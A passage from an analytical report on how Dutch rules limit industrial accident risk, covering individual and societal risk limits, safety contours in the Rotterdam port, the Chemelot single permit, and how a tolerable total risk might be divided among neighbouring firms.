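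*Premises* also set a negligible level, a hundred times lower than the maximum. For individual risk from accidents, this was 1 in 100 million a year. Societal risk also had a lower line. Beroggi and colleagues say the aim was to reduce every risk between the two levels to the negligible one within a generation. According to PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the goal in the first national plan was to do this before 2010.

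Holding each source to the negligible level could have made a combined limit unnecessary, because the risks from a hundred such sources add up to one in a million, the maximum for a single source. The government used similar reasoning for chemical pollution. It generally set its target for each substance at a hundredth of the maximum, partly because people are exposed to many substances at once.

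According to RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment, the aim proved unrealistic for radiation and the government dropped it. The government also gave up the negligible level for accidents in the 1990s, and relied instead on the general principle of keeping risks as low as reasonably achievable. Like its British counterpart, that principle applies to each operator separately and does not limit the combined risk from all operators.

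The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) raised this problem in its review of the policy. Many bodies may each reasonably believe that they can take a risk on their own, although "the combined risk can increase to intolerable proportions". The Council's committee distinguished routine "operational" problems, for which fixed limits work, from "strategic" ones that are larger, more uncertain and more important to society, such as the development of the port of Rotterdam with its industry. The government had no generally accepted approach to strategic problems. One option the committee listed was to break them down into parts for which an approach already existed.

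Dutch accident policy did much the same by judging one site at a time. This makes the work manageable, but the risk to a resident of Rotterdam is still the sum of the risks from all the sites, and somebody has to add them up.

### From a limit to an orientation value

In 1989 the line for societal risk was a maximum. During the 1990s it became an orientation value, a guide level that authorities must consider but may exceed if they give reasons.

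A strict limit on societal risk would have been hard to enforce because societal risk depends on how many people live nearby as well as on the plant. Suppose a plant has one possible accident, which would kill 20 people and has a frequency of 2 in a million a year. The line allows 2.5 in a million at 20 deaths, so the plant passes. If the town then doubles the number of people nearby, the same accident would kill 40. The line allows only 0.625 in a million at 40 deaths, so the plant is now more than three times over it, although nothing at the plant has changed. Under a strict limit, the town could not build the new homes unless the plant cut its risk by more than two thirds. Under an orientation value, the authority can decide whether the homes are worth the extra danger.

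For the transport of dangerous goods, the government set the orientation value at 10⁻² / N² per kilometre of road, railway or waterway. A town with three kilometres of busy railway thus has three stretches to compare with that value, and an accident on any of them could harm the town. The amount of risk allowed therefore depends on the unit chosen, as it did with the British "single major industrial activity".

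Rules on calculating societal risk entered Dutch law in the major-accidents decree of 1999. *Groepsrisico chemie sterk afgenomen* ("Societal risk from chemical plants greatly reduced"), a report by the environment ministry (VROM), counts how often plants exceeded the orientation value. It also discusses differences of interpretation that affect the count, such as which people near a plant to include, whether to use the permitted or the average quantity of a substance, how far out to draw the area, and what to do when a company splits up. The calculated risk can therefore fall because the interpretation changed, even if the plant is no safer.

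Where the authority draws a site's boundary can determine whether the risk exceeds the orientation value. Suppose one company has two groups of tanks, and each could cause an accident with 50 deaths at a frequency of 3 in ten million a year. The orientation value at 50 deaths is 4 in ten million. Together the tanks reach 6 in ten million, so the authority has to explain why it accepts more than the orientation value. If the company sells one group to another firm and the authority treats the two as separate sites, neither exceeds the value, although the people living nearby are in the same danger as before.

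### The 2004 decree

In 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede and killed 23 people. The authorities drew up the list of unsafe situations, which was supposed to include the 600 remaining LPG stations, only after this explosion. The government also finally wrote the limits into law. It published a draft, *Ontwerp-besluit vaststelling milieukwaliteitseisen voor externe veiligheid van inrichtingen*, in February 2002 (Staatscourant, 2002), and then the External Safety (Establishments) Decree in the official journal of Dutch laws (Staatsblad, 2004).

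Under the decree, an authority may not allow new homes or schools where the location-based risk from an establishment is above one in a million a year. The same limit applies to other places where many people spend much of the day, such as offices and hotels of more than 1,500 square metres and campsites for more than 50 people staying several days. For less vulnerable buildings, such as smaller offices, the figure is a target that authorities can depart from for serious reasons. Where existing homes faced a risk between 1 and 10 in a million a year, authorities had until 2010 to bring them within the limit.

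| Policy or law | Individual risk | Societal risk | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPG memorandum, 1984 | First limit | First limit | Government policy |
| *Premises for Risk Management*, 1988–89 | 1 in a million for one source; 10 in a million for all; negligible at 1 in 100 million | Maximum of 10⁻³ / N²; negligible line a hundred times lower | Government policy, with binding rules postponed |
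| Major-accidents decree, 1999 | No binding limit | Orientation value of 10⁻³ / N² | Binding rules on calculating and weighing societal risk |
| External Safety (Establishments) Decree, 2004 | 1 in a million for each establishment | Orientation value of 10⁻³ / N² for each establishment | Binding limit for individual risk; binding duty to justify societal risk |

Both measures in the decree concern accidents inside one establishment. *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning* (van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, 2013) defines location-based risk as counting only deaths from an accident "within an establishment". If an accident at a neighbouring site could kill the same person, that risk counts only towards the neighbour's figure.

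The decree limits the risk from each establishment, which matches how Dutch authorities issue permits. They give a permit to one operator for one establishment, and can refuse it, attach conditions or take it away. Limiting each establishment has the practical advantage that the HSE saw in limiting each nuclear plant separately, and a permit cannot become unlawful because somebody builds another plant next door. The government had also held back binding rules in 1989 because it knew little about the actual risks outside the chemical industry or how limits would affect building plans, and the effects of limiting one site at a time were easier to predict.

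The decree forbids new homes inside any operator's one-in-a-million contour, which includes places where two contours overlap. Outside all the contours, the risk from each site is below one in a million, but the sum may not be. Nobody adds up the risks there, and a map of the separate contours does not show the combined risk, so the council can approve homes.

Such a gap is limited in size, since the total risk outside all the contours is always less than one in a million times the number of sites. With three operators it stays under 3 in a million, well within the 10 in a million intended for all sources in the 1989 policy. This at most threefold difference is also smaller than the tenfold uncertainty in the estimates. But the gap can cover a lot of land. Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues (2013) point out in *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method*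 that the calculated risk may change little over hundreds of metres. There, a modest extra risk from a neighbour could push the contour for the total out a long way.

Some establishments have no calculated risk figure to add. Uijt de Haag and colleagues list the types for which authorities look up a fixed distance in a table, including LPG filling stations, smaller warehouses and cooling plants with less than ten tonnes of ammonia. The table gives the minimum distance to homes, but not the risk at homes beyond that distance.

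### The duty to justify

The decree sets no limit for societal risk, but an authority that grants a permit or approves building near an establishment has to account for it. The authority must report how many people are or will be nearby, and compare the societal risk before and after the decision with the orientation value. It must also consider measures at the plant, alternative locations, whether people could escape, and whether the emergency services could cope. The regional fire service may advise on these last two questions.

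The duty to justify societal risk also applies to changes below the orientation value. A council cannot approve 300 homes near a chlorine store merely because the risk curve stays below that value. If its reasons hold up, it also need not refuse them merely because the curve exceeds the value. The ministry's report describes the change from the 1999 decree to the 2004 decree as a move from weighing societal risk to a duty to justify it.

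This is more flexible than a numerical limit and, unlike one, takes account of benefits. It is weaker in an industrial area because each establishment is compared with the orientation value separately. Suppose the new homes are near three sites, and the societal risk from each rises from 50 to 70 per cent of the orientation value for a given number of deaths. The council has to explain three increases that all end below the value, but not that accidents with that many deaths are now 2.1 times as frequent as the value allows for one site, because none of the three calculations includes the combined frequency.

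### Disagreement over the calculations

Once the one-in-a-million risk limit became law, a few metres on a map could determine whether a landowner was allowed to build, so the risk calculations came under scrutiny. A comparison RIVM published in 2001 had already shown that different consultants using different software got significantly different results for the same plants.

The government responded by requiring analysts, from 2006, to use SAFETI-NL, a restricted version of the program that had grown out of the Rijnmond work, with a manual that fixed most of the inputs. Fixing the inputs removed much of the disagreement but did not show which of the earlier answers had been right.

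The Hazardous Substances Council, an official advisory body, tested the method on the accident that mattered most for LPG stations, a BLEVE (boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion) of a road tanker. The tanker bursts while full of pressurised liquid and can release its contents in a fireball. Van Xanten and colleagues, who were members of the Council, traced the prescribed probability to three surveys from 1969 to 1975 that mainly covered steam vessels. The COVO study had divided the rate from those surveys by at least ten without a thorough explanation. The Dutch figure for a BLEVE was between 0.07 and 0.25 in a million a year, while the British HSE used 10 in a million for fixed installations, 40 to 140 times as much.

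The position of the contour depends heavily on the probability of a BLEVE. For a station that sells 1,000 cubic metres of LPG a year and receives it from tankers without heat insulation, the one-in-a-million contour lies 50 metres from the filling point. If a BLEVE is 50 per cent more likely, the contour moves to 100 metres, which quadruples the area inside it. If a BLEVE is ten times as likely, the contour moves to 190 metres. A neighbouring site that raised the risk around the station by half would move the contour for the total risk just as far as a 50 per cent rise in the BLEVE probability, but the prescribed calculation leaves out neighbouring sites.

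Some of the errors made the plants look more dangerous than they were. The Dutch method uses a formula from TNO to estimate how many people a fireball kills. For a tanker with 26.7 tonnes of LPG, it predicts that more than half of the people within 200 metres would die. With the HSE's formula the distance is 130 metres, and with one from Lees's handbook it is 70 metres. The Dutch method therefore overestimated the deaths from a burst tanker, although it underestimated how often tankers burst. The two errors may partly cancel out for LPG, but there is no reason to expect the same for a chlorine store, so a total for several kinds of plant could overstate the share of the risk that comes from some of them.

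The Council also found that policy had taken precedence over physics in at least one part of the manual. The chance that escaping gas catches fire immediately depends on why the tank failed, because a fire under the tank will certainly ignite the gas and a collision may not. The manual instead based this chance on the amount released, and the stated reason was to keep the results in line with earlier assessments.

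Their broadest objection was that the method gave operators little reason to improve. Like the cheaper method that Cox and Comer proposed for Rijnmond, it used average failure rates, which don't reflect how well a plant is run. Operators who did more than the standard got little or no credit, and those who did less might not see their calculated risk rise. The method also assumed that everyone escapes the heat of a fire within 20 seconds, although nursing home residents need longer than office workers.

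Uijt de Haag and colleagues, whose institute manages the method, replied that it was a tool for making decisions. Authorities could now open and check an operator's input files, and there were fewer arguments over assumptions. Where the standard model did not fit, an operator could propose a better one if it was well documented, validated and available to competitors. There had been two such requests in five years. They rejected one for lack of information and found that the other, a model of jet fires at a gas-processing plant, would be acceptable if others could use it too.

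They conceded much of the criticism. The data on failures dated back to the 1960s, the method used very few accident scenarios, and it was difficult to give credit for preventive measures. Every software update required a change in legislation, so the prescribed version was falling behind the commercial one. About 190 organisations were licensed to use the software, but together they carried out only about 250 assessments a year, and many users had little experience. In 2013 the authorities decided to leave the checking to a few groups of experts.

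A developer who has bought land needs the risk calculation to produce a contour that stays where it is, while an engineer deciding where best to spend money on safety needs it to produce figures that respond to what the operator does. Van Xanten and colleagues suggested using risk figures more to compare options and less as a pass mark. They also asked planners to pay more attention to neighbouring establishments, including cumulative risk and domino effects, and to consider treating an area as a whole, which might allow safety measures that were not feasible on a smaller scale.

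## How do Dutch rules treat an industrial area shared by several operators?

In 2013 van Xanten and colleagues recommended treating an industrial area as a whole, and Dutch authorities had two ways of doing so. In the port of Rotterdam they drew a line round each harbour area and required every company's risk contour to stay inside it. At Chemelot, a chemical complex in the south of the country, a single environmental permit covered the whole site and all its operators. Elsewhere an authority judged each establishment separately, so the result depended on the boundaries between establishments.

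### Where one establishment ends

Until 2024, the Environmental Management Act treated installations as a single establishment if they belonged to the same company, stood close together and had technical, organisational or functional ties. Ownership therefore helped to decide whether an analyst added the risks from two neighbouring groups of tanks before comparing the total with the limit.

Neither risk measure depends on whether the accident scenarios come from one plant or several, according to *Cumulatie in risico- en veiligheidsvraagstukken* (2016) ("cumulation in questions of risk and safety"), a study for the infrastructure ministry.

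Before the 2004 decree, a company could not easily gain a second risk allowance by splitting into two legal entities. Authorities treated each half as a neighbour that needed protection from the other, which usually led to stricter requirements. The decree removed this obstacle by no longer applying the risk limit at neighbouring hazardous companies.

The decree also treated plants and homes differently. When a company applied to build or alter a plant, the authority looked only at the risk from that plant. When a council wanted to allow homes, it had to consider the risk from "one or more" establishments nearby. The ministry's study interprets the housing rule as limiting the combined risk to one in a million, which is ten times stricter than the 1989 limit on risk from all sources. When the government set the 1989 limit, it knew of only one place in the country that came close to it.

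If this interpretation is right, the outcome depends on the order of the decisions. Suppose a refinery imposes a risk of 0.7 in a million on an empty field, and another company wants to build a chemical store that would add 0.6 in a million. If the council considers homes in the field first, they pass because the risk there is 0.7. The store then passes because its own risk is only 0.6, and the residents face a combined risk of 1.3 in a million. If the store gets its permit first, the risk in the field is 1.3 and the council cannot approve the homes.

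The official handbook to the decree supports a looser interpretation. According to the handbook, the decree has no standard for cumulation or domino effects, and an authority may take them into account in individual cases however it chooses. A council could then approve the homes in either order, since neither company alone exceeds the limit. Practice seems to have been closer to the handbook. According to the ministry's study, assessments of both individual and societal risk considered only one establishment at a time.

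The Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, took the stricter view in a pipeline case on 19 June 2013. According to the ministry's study, which cites a paper by the gas network company Gasunie, the court held that the housing rule takes precedence over the permit rules. The total risk from all permitted activities may not exceed the limit at people's homes, and an authority may not grant a permit that would push the total above that limit. In the example, the chemical store would be refused even if the homes came first.

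According to the study, only this ruling still stopped companies from splitting a plant to double their allowance. It is a narrow basis for a general rule because the case fell under a separate decree on pipelines. Still, it protects residents more than the handbook does, because it requires whoever grants the next permit to add up the risks first.

The ministry commissioned the study partly because the Senate had asked for one consistent way of weighing risks. Kleinjans, Ale and à Campo (2016), in *Cumulatie in risico- en veiligheidsvraagstukken*, the main report of the same study, found that officials had been discussing cumulation for thirty years. A 1993 research programme produced many maps of places where two or more environmental hazards overlapped, but concluded that the subject was extremely complex. External-safety officials told the researchers that concern about cumulation was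 mostly regional and that the national government had only a limited role.

Kleinjans and colleagues proposed options ranging from doing nothing to making cumulation central to the planned Environment and Planning Act. They defined cumulation broadly, to include residents' worries and everyday nuisance as well as measurable risk. This definition reflects how people experience an industrial area, but it's hard to turn into a limit that an official could check.

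### Drawing a line round an industrial area

Article 14 of the 2004 decree allowed authorities to draw a safety contour round an area of hazardous companies. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Ontwerpbesluit tot vaststelling van de Veiligheidscontour Waalhaven*, the draft decision of June 2016 for one of Rotterdam's harbours, describes the process. The province of South Holland and the municipality of Rotterdam drew the contour because they granted the companies' environmental permits. They needed the agreement of the city council, which controlled zoning. The port authority and the regional emergency services also took part.

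Without a safety contour, a company's risk could grow until its one-in-a-million contour reached the nearest home, and new housing could spread until it reached that contour. Whoever built first therefore restricted everyone else. The safety contour fixed the boundary in advance, so the companies and the city knew how far they could expand.

Inside the line, authorities could allow new homes, schools, offices and similar buildings only if they had a "functional binding" with the area or its hazardous companies. In the Waalhaven and the neighbouring Eemhaven, a building met this test if people used it mainly to store or transport goods, or to exchange goods, services or staff with companies in the port. This could include a shipping agent's office but not a block of flats. Smaller offices, scattered houses and other less vulnerable buildings that already stood inside the line could remain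 without a functional binding.

When a company wanted to open or expand inside the area, the authority checked whether the company's own one-in-a-million contour would stay within the line, but not the distance to buildings with a functional binding. A large office for port workers could therefore stand inside a neighbouring company's one-in-a-million contour, which the ordinary rules would have forbidden.

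The safety contour limited how far each company's risk could reach, but it did not cap their combined risk. The companies' own contours could overlap, so an expansion by one did not reduce the others' room to expand. The combined risk on the safety contour could therefore exceed one in a million while every company complied.

Some official descriptions overstate the protection. The zoning texts for several Rotterdam harbours, reproduced in *Veiligheidscontour en voorkomen illegaal gebruik*, say the legal system ensures that location-based risk on and outside the line cannot increase further. That holds for each company's one-in-a-million contour, but the combined risk can still rise as more companies arrive. The Waalhaven decision more precisely describes the line as a policy boundary for the risks of "individual establishments".

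A company whose contour would cross the line has to reduce its risk or persuade the authorities to move the line. According to Provincie Zuid-Holland, they moved it at least once, at the Abel Tasmanstraat in the Eemhaven, to bring a company already there inside it. The authorities could not draw a new line across contours they had already permitted, as Provincie Zuid-Holland's *GS-voorstel veiligheidscontour Maasvlakte 1 en Maasvlakte 2* explains, so existing companies kept at least the room they had.

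At the Waalhaven, the authorities also left slack for the largest contours that new companies might need, for growth at existing ones, and for changes in the calculation method. Such changes had moved contours in the past even when the companies had changed nothing, and a tight line could have made an existing plant impossible to license. The slack protects companies from errors in the calculation, but it also lets the real risk near the line grow.

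The safety contour does not directly affect societal risk. Kuppen and Rombouts (2013) tested this in *Milieueffectrapport Havenbestemmingsplannen*, the environmental impact report for the port's zoning plans, using imaginary but representative plants near the densely populated town of Vlaardingen. They found that the contour's exact position made no difference to societal risk. Most of the cases in which a plant's possible effects reached the surrounding towns involved toxic clouds, which can kill people far beyond the one-in-a-million contour.

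Official documents differ on how societal risk is treated. A background note to a later revision, Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Herziening veiligheidscontour Maasvlakte 1 en Maasvlakte 2* (2022), states that permits inside a safety contour need not take societal risk into account. The Waalhaven decision states that authorities justify the societal risk in the zoning plan and in each company's permit. The decision is probably the better guide, because the city prepared a detailed justification for that plan.

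### The Rotterdam port

Kuppen and Rombouts counted more than 110 companies in Rotterdam that fell under the decree and got their permits from the municipality, and another 76 that got them from the province. Three companies in the Botlek-Vondelingenplaat area had vulnerable buildings inside their one-in-a-million risk contours, and the authorities had to correct this.

In 2014 the authorities adopted safety contours for Botlek-Vondelingenplaat, for Europoort and the adjoining Landtong, for Maasvlakte 1 and 2 (port areas on land reclaimed from the sea), and for the seaports of nearby Dordrecht. By 2018 they had added contours for the Waalhaven, and for the Eemhaven with the Albrandswaard distribution park. They adopted the Waalhaven contour as drafted (Provincie Zuid-Holland, 2018). The province noted in 2022 that together these contours covered the whole port and industrial complex.

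When the authorities drew the Waalhaven line, they had to decide which buildings to protect. They left out a large office building because businesses with no connection to the port could rent space there. They also left out a campus and the site of a planned floating hotel. But they included a group of allotment gardens, although the gardeners had no functional binding with the port, because the contour of the Uniport cargo terminal already crossed part of the gardens and might spread further. They looked for another site for the gardens nearby but found none. The emergency services advised on warnings and places to shelter from a toxic cloud, and the port authority paid for the measures, according to Provincie Zuid-Holland's *GS-voorstel vaststelling veiligheidscontour Waalhaven*.

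On the Maasvlakte, the authorities left a temporary hole in the middle of the safety contour for Futureland, a popular visitor centre. Officials called the hole the "donut" and planned to close it when the centre left. In 2022 Rotterdam asked for a notch at the edge of the contour so that a replacement centre could stand near the beach.

*Indicators for Assessing the Quantitative Effects of External Safety Policy* (van Steen, Biemans and colleagues, 2013) comes closest to a calculation for a whole industrial area. For two parts of Rijnmond, it compares the sum of the areas inside each company's contour with an "integrated" area. It treats the difference as a measure of overlap, so the integrated area is probably the land inside at least one contour. If so, dividing the sum by the integrated area gives the average number of contours covering each hectare of that land.

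| Part of Rijnmond and contour | Total of separate areas (hectares) | Integrated area (hectares) | Average number of overlapping contours |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 establishments, 1 in a million | 2,020 | 1,390 | 1.5 |
| About 30 establishments, 1 in 100 million | 11,420 | 3,570 | 3.2 |
| Seven establishments, 1 in a million | 560 | 500 | 1.1 |
| Seven establishments, 1 in 100 million | 3,130 | 2,260 | 1.4 |

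Around the larger group, the average place inside the outer contours was exposed to risk from about three companies at once. About 14,000 people lived inside the outer contours but outside the one-in-a-million contours. The figures do not include how many of them faced a combined risk above one in a million.

Van Steen and colleagues regarded a large overlap as a success, because hazardous companies that stand close together take up less land and expose fewer people. They wanted new companies to settle where they would not enlarge the integrated area. However, placing companies close together can increase the risk to people who remain exposed to several plants.

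### Societal risk in the Waalhaven and Eemhaven

Planners calculated the societal risk around the Waalhaven and Eemhaven separately for each company in *Groepsrisicoverantwoording ontwerpbestemmingsplan Waal-Eemhaven* (2016). They gave the highest point of each company's FN curve as a multiple of the orientation value, so a figure above 1 means the company exceeds that value. They compared the existing situation with one in which new companies and offices had filled the available sites.

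| Company | Existing situation | After development, counting staff of hazardous companies | After development, leaving them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinweg, Dodewaardstraat | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Rail Service Center | 0.93 | 1.36 | 0.26 |
| Rotterdam Short Sea Terminals | 0.64 | 1.25 | 0.26 |
| Uniport | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.96 |

Provincial policy was to leave the staff of hazardous companies out of the group risk calculation. Three of the four companies stay below the orientation value when staff are left out but exceed it when the planners count everyone, even though the same people are in danger in both cases.

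Calculating a combined figure for these three companies would require the whole of each curve, because the curves may peak at different numbers of deaths. The table still gives bounds, since the combined figure can't be lower than the highest company's figure or higher than the sum of all three. If the staff of hazardous companies are left out, it would be between 0.96 and 1.48, so it may exceed the value for one establishment. If they are counted, it would be between 1.36 and 3.67, which is above that value.

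Steinweg's figure of 13.5 was based on the most that its permit allowed, but the company handled less in practice. Most of the possible victims were residents of the Charlois district and people in nearby offices. The city was negotiating a lower limit on the company's activities. At another Steinweg site, a revised permit application had already reduced the societal risk to almost nothing, which suggests that part of the calculated risk came from unused capacity in old permits.

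The planners also compared each form of transport separately with the orientation value and concluded that each was acceptable. Rail reached at most 0.35 times the value, road at most 0.49 times, and pipelines less than a tenth. Rotterdam's policy was to give more weight to the quality of the justification and the safety measures than to the level of societal risk itself.

The measures include doors, windows and ventilation that people can close against toxic gas, and protection from flying glass. They apply to new buildings inside the safety contour and to buildings that undergo major alterations. According to *Veiligheidscontour en voorkomen illegaal gebruik*, a 2026 planning document for the port, one reason for them is that location-based risk inside the contour may keep rising. Planners also worried that emergency services might not know about squatters in empty buildings during an accident.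 They favoured demolishing empty buildings if nobody could find a suitable new use for them.

### One permit for Chemelot

Chemelot covers 800 hectares next to the towns of Sittard-Geleen, Stein and Beek. DSM, whose Beek plant exploded in 1975, once ran all the chemical plants there. It then sold them to other companies, and by 2018 the site had more than 150 companies and institutions. Eleven companies used enough dangerous material to fall under the Dutch major-accidents decree. The plants still depended closely on one another.

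An umbrella environmental permit covered all the companies in the Chemelot chemical cluster. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Chemistry in cooperation* (2018), a partnership called Chemelot Site Permit held this permit and had formal powers over the companies' compliance, so they had to cooperate. The Board, an independent body that investigates accidents, knew of no other Dutch chemical cluster of this size with such a permit.

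If authorities treat the site as one establishment under a single permit, the risks from all its plants count towards one limit at the homes outside. A new plant has to fit under that limit together with its neighbours, and a company cannot gain a second allowance by selling half its tanks to another company on the site. This protects residents better than a safety contour, which limits each company's risk separately.

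However, people inside the site may lose protection, because the 2004 decree defined location-based risk at places outside the establishment. About 2,500 researchers, entrepreneurs and students worked at the Chemelot Campus, which was within the complex. The limit would have protected a large laboratory or office building there from a neighbouring chemical plant if the plant had been a separate establishment, but not if both belonged to the same one.

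The Safety Board began its investigation after several accidents in 2015 and four serious ones in 2016, one of which killed a person. It found poor maintenance, inadequate work instructions and a failure to learn from earlier accidents. Many of the plants dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and some gave operators only a limited view of what was happening inside them. The companies tried to control risk mainly by complying with the rules, and the Board considered this insufficient for such a large site so close to homes.

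The Board also found that regulators did not explicitly monitor how companies under one site permit controlled the risks they posed to each other. The shared permit had made the companies a single source of risk for neighbours outside the site. The Board asked the infrastructure minister to ensure control of domino effects between such companies "in a similar manner" to those between separate major-hazard companies.

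An accident on 31 May 2018, shortly before the Board published its report, showed the problem. While workers were starting up a melamine plant owned by OCI Nitrogen, more ammonia than usual escaped through a chimney. The weather brought it down on the neighbouring Fibrant plant, where hundreds of people were doing maintenance. Those in charge learned how large the release was only when some of these people fell ill.

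The Board recommended joint safety targets stricter than the law, a systematic review of old plants, and independent critics in the site's management. It wanted the law to keep allowing umbrella permits, because the partnership had helped companies comply with complicated rules and organise a joint emergency service. But a permit holder that represents the companies may be reluctant to press its most powerful members, so the Board expected the large companies to support targets stricter than their own.

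The provincial government of Limburg also had conflicting roles. It granted and enforced the permit, held shares in the campus and paid for projects meant to help the site grow. The Board found no explicit, transparent weighing of the campus's benefits against the danger to the people there. It asked the province to make further growth depend on progress in safety, and asked the campus and the permit holder to consider the risk openly before adding more non-industrial activities.

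### The Environment and Planning Act

The Environment and Planning Act replaced the old rules on 1 January 2024. The limit for location-based risk is still one in a million a year, but authorities now apply it to an activity or installation. According to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, a guide from NIPV, the Dutch institute for public safety, analysts add all of a company's installations together only at Seveso establishments. These are sites covered by the European directive on major accidents, which defines an establishment as the whole location under one operator's control.

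For smaller companies the unit has therefore become narrower. Suppose a company has two installations that each impose a risk of 0.6 in a million on the same house. Where the 2004 decree required a calculation, the analyst would have added the two risks to get 1.2 in a million, which is above the limit. Under the new Act both installations can pass, unless the company is a Seveso establishment.

Under the directive's definition, the treatment of a shared site such as Chemelot depends on who controls the whole location. Authorities would add up the risks from all the plants if they regarded the permit partnership as the operator, but only those from the installations within each company if they regarded each major-hazard company as the operator of its own establishment. Kleinjans and colleagues had hoped that the Act would bring cumulative risk into decisions, but for the limit on location-based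 risk, it reduced the unit over which risks are ordinarily added.

The Act replaced the safety contour with a "risk area". A municipality can designate one in its environment plan, the successor to the zoning plan, to bring hazardous companies together. The municipality must keep location-based risk on the area's boundary within one in a million a year, and can restrict buildings inside, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*. Gemeente Westland (2026), a municipality near Rotterdam, says these areas are meant to give companies more room and show people nearby how far the risk may grow. Like the safety contour, a risk area reserves space for hazardous companies without dividing a total risk among them.

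The Act also introduced separate attention areas for fire, explosions and toxic clouds. These show where people indoors may not be safe from an accident without extra protection. According to IPLO's official explanation, *Animatie Aandachtsgebieden Omgevingsplan*, heat is the main danger in a fire attention area, and anyone who wants to build there has to take protective measures. Municipalities can require stronger buildings in designated parts of the fire and explosion areas.

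Authorities can use attention areas to deal with societal risk, or they can still calculate it themselves or ask the applicant to. In a cluster, the areas make it easy to see that several plants threaten the same street, whoever owns them. But like the HSE's plan of "Riverside", they show how far an accident could reach and not how often one might happen.

The government has also drafted an update to the prescribed risk calculation. It would replace the October 2020 rules with those of January 2025, and version 8 of the SAFETI-NL program with version 9.2. The update could move the calculated contours of companies near the edge of a safety contour or risk area.

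## In what ways can a tolerable total be divided among neighbouring firms?

A regulator that limits the total risk from a cluster must also decide how much of that total each firm may use. Neither Britain nor the Netherlands divided a total among neighbouring plants, because Canvey had no limit and the Dutch figure for all sources combined never became binding. Their decisions still resemble most of the rules a regulator could choose.

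| Rule | What a firm may do | Closest British or Dutch practice |
|---|---|---|
| Same cap for every source | Impose risk up to a fixed level, however many neighbours it has | British site limits; the Dutch limit for each establishment |
| Equal shares | Use the total divided by the number of firms | The HSE's 1988 limit for a programme of reactors, if they split it equally |
| Proportional cuts | Keep the same fraction of its present risk as everyone else | None |
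| Priority for existing firms | Keep what it has, while later arrivals use what is left | The Dutch court ruling of 2013 on a pipeline |
| Cheapest reduction first | Keep its risk unless it can cut more cheaply than its neighbours | Canvey, though without a total |
| Boundary round the area | Anything that keeps the total at the boundary within the limit | The single permit at Chemelot; in part, the Rotterdam safety contours |

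At Canvey the HSE asked for risk reductions wherever they were easy, which resembles cutting risk where it is cheapest, but it had no total to aim for. According to the IAEA's *Guidelines for integrated risk assessment and management in large industrial areas* (1998), Dutch authorities also chose measures against unacceptable risks by their cost effectiveness.

### Five plants and one house

An invented cluster shows how much the choice of rule matters. A refinery arrived first, followed by a gas terminal, a tank farm, a chemical works and a warehouse. In that order, they impose yearly risks of 6, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 in a million at the nearest house, a total of 12.5 in a million. The regulator's limit is 10 in a million, the figure in the 1989 Dutch policy, so the five firms have to cut 2.5 in a million between them.

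Reducing the risk at the house by one in a million a year costs the refinery £4 million, the gas terminal £1 million, the tank farm £3 million, the chemical works £5 million and the warehouse £6 million. For simplicity, the example assumes that each further reduction of one in a million costs a firm the same amount. The table shows the risk that each plant could still impose, in chances per million a year.

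| Rule | Refinery | Gas terminal | Tank farm | Chemical works | Warehouse | Total | Cost of the cuts (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present situation | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Cap of 1 each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 25 |
| Equal shares of 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17 |
| Proportional cuts | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 | 8.2 |
| Priority by arrival | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
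| Cheapest reduction first | 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 2.5 |

The boundary rule has no row because the firms would settle the division among themselves.

### The same cap for every source

The cap costs the most, but it removes 8 in a million of risk, while the limit on the total requires removing only 2.5. The residents gain from the extra reduction, and the refinery pays £20 million of the £25 million cost. The chemical works and the warehouse pay nothing.

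The low total depends on there being only five plants. Twelve plants that each imposed a risk of 1 in a million would bring the total to 12 in a million, above the limit, even though each plant complied individually. A newcomer has a clear target for its own design, but no reason to prefer a site with fewer neighbours.

The cap is also the easiest rule to enforce, which probably explains its popularity with regulators better than any argument about fairness does.

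### Equal shares

Dividing 10 by five firms gives each a share of 2. The chemical works uses only half of its share and the warehouse a quarter, so 2.5 of the total stays unused while the refinery and the gas terminal spend £17 million. The regulator could pass the unused allowance to the firms that need it, letting the refinery impose 3.5 and leaving the others as they are. That would bring the total to exactly 10 and cost £10 million.

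Each new firm reduces the shares of the existing ones. A sixth firm would lower each share to 1.67, and the tank farm, which had complied at 2, would have to cut its risk. Existing firms would therefore have good reason to oppose any new neighbour, and the regulator would need the power to reopen old permits whenever one arrived.

Under equal shares, as under the Dutch limits, a firm can gain by splitting. If the refinery's owner sold half the plant to another company, there would be six shares instead of five, and the two halves could together impose 3.33 where the whole refinery had been allowed 2. Equal shares suit a series of similar reactors better than a refinery beside a warehouse.

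### Proportional cuts

Under this rule every plant multiplies its risk by 0.8. All five firms pay, from £0.6 million for the warehouse to £4.8 million for the refinery, so no firm can complain that a neighbour was exempt. But the refinery keeps 48 per cent of the tolerable total because it was the most dangerous plant at the start.

Proportional cuts penalise firms that improved early. If the tank farm had halved its risk from 4 to 2 before the regulator acted, it would still have to cut another fifth, the same fraction as a neighbour that had done nothing. A firm that expects proportional cuts therefore does better to delay improvements until the regulator acts.

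A plant also gains by reporting a high starting figure. If the chemical works persuaded the regulator that its risk was 2 instead of 1, the apparent total would be 13.5, and every plant would have to multiply its risk by 0.74. The chemical works' allowance would be 1.48, so it would not have to cut at all, while the others would have to cut by 26 per cent instead of 20. Enforcing the rule therefore requires an agreed starting year and the same calculation method for every plant. A newcomer has no past risk to scale down, so the regulator needs a separate rule to set its starting allowance.

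### Priority for existing firms

If the regulator allocates the total by date of arrival, the refinery and the gas terminal take 9 of the 10, the tank farm gets the last 1, and the chemical works and the warehouse get nothing. The £11 million in the table understates the cost to the late arrivals, because a plant allowed to impose no risk would probably have to give up its hazardous materials or close.

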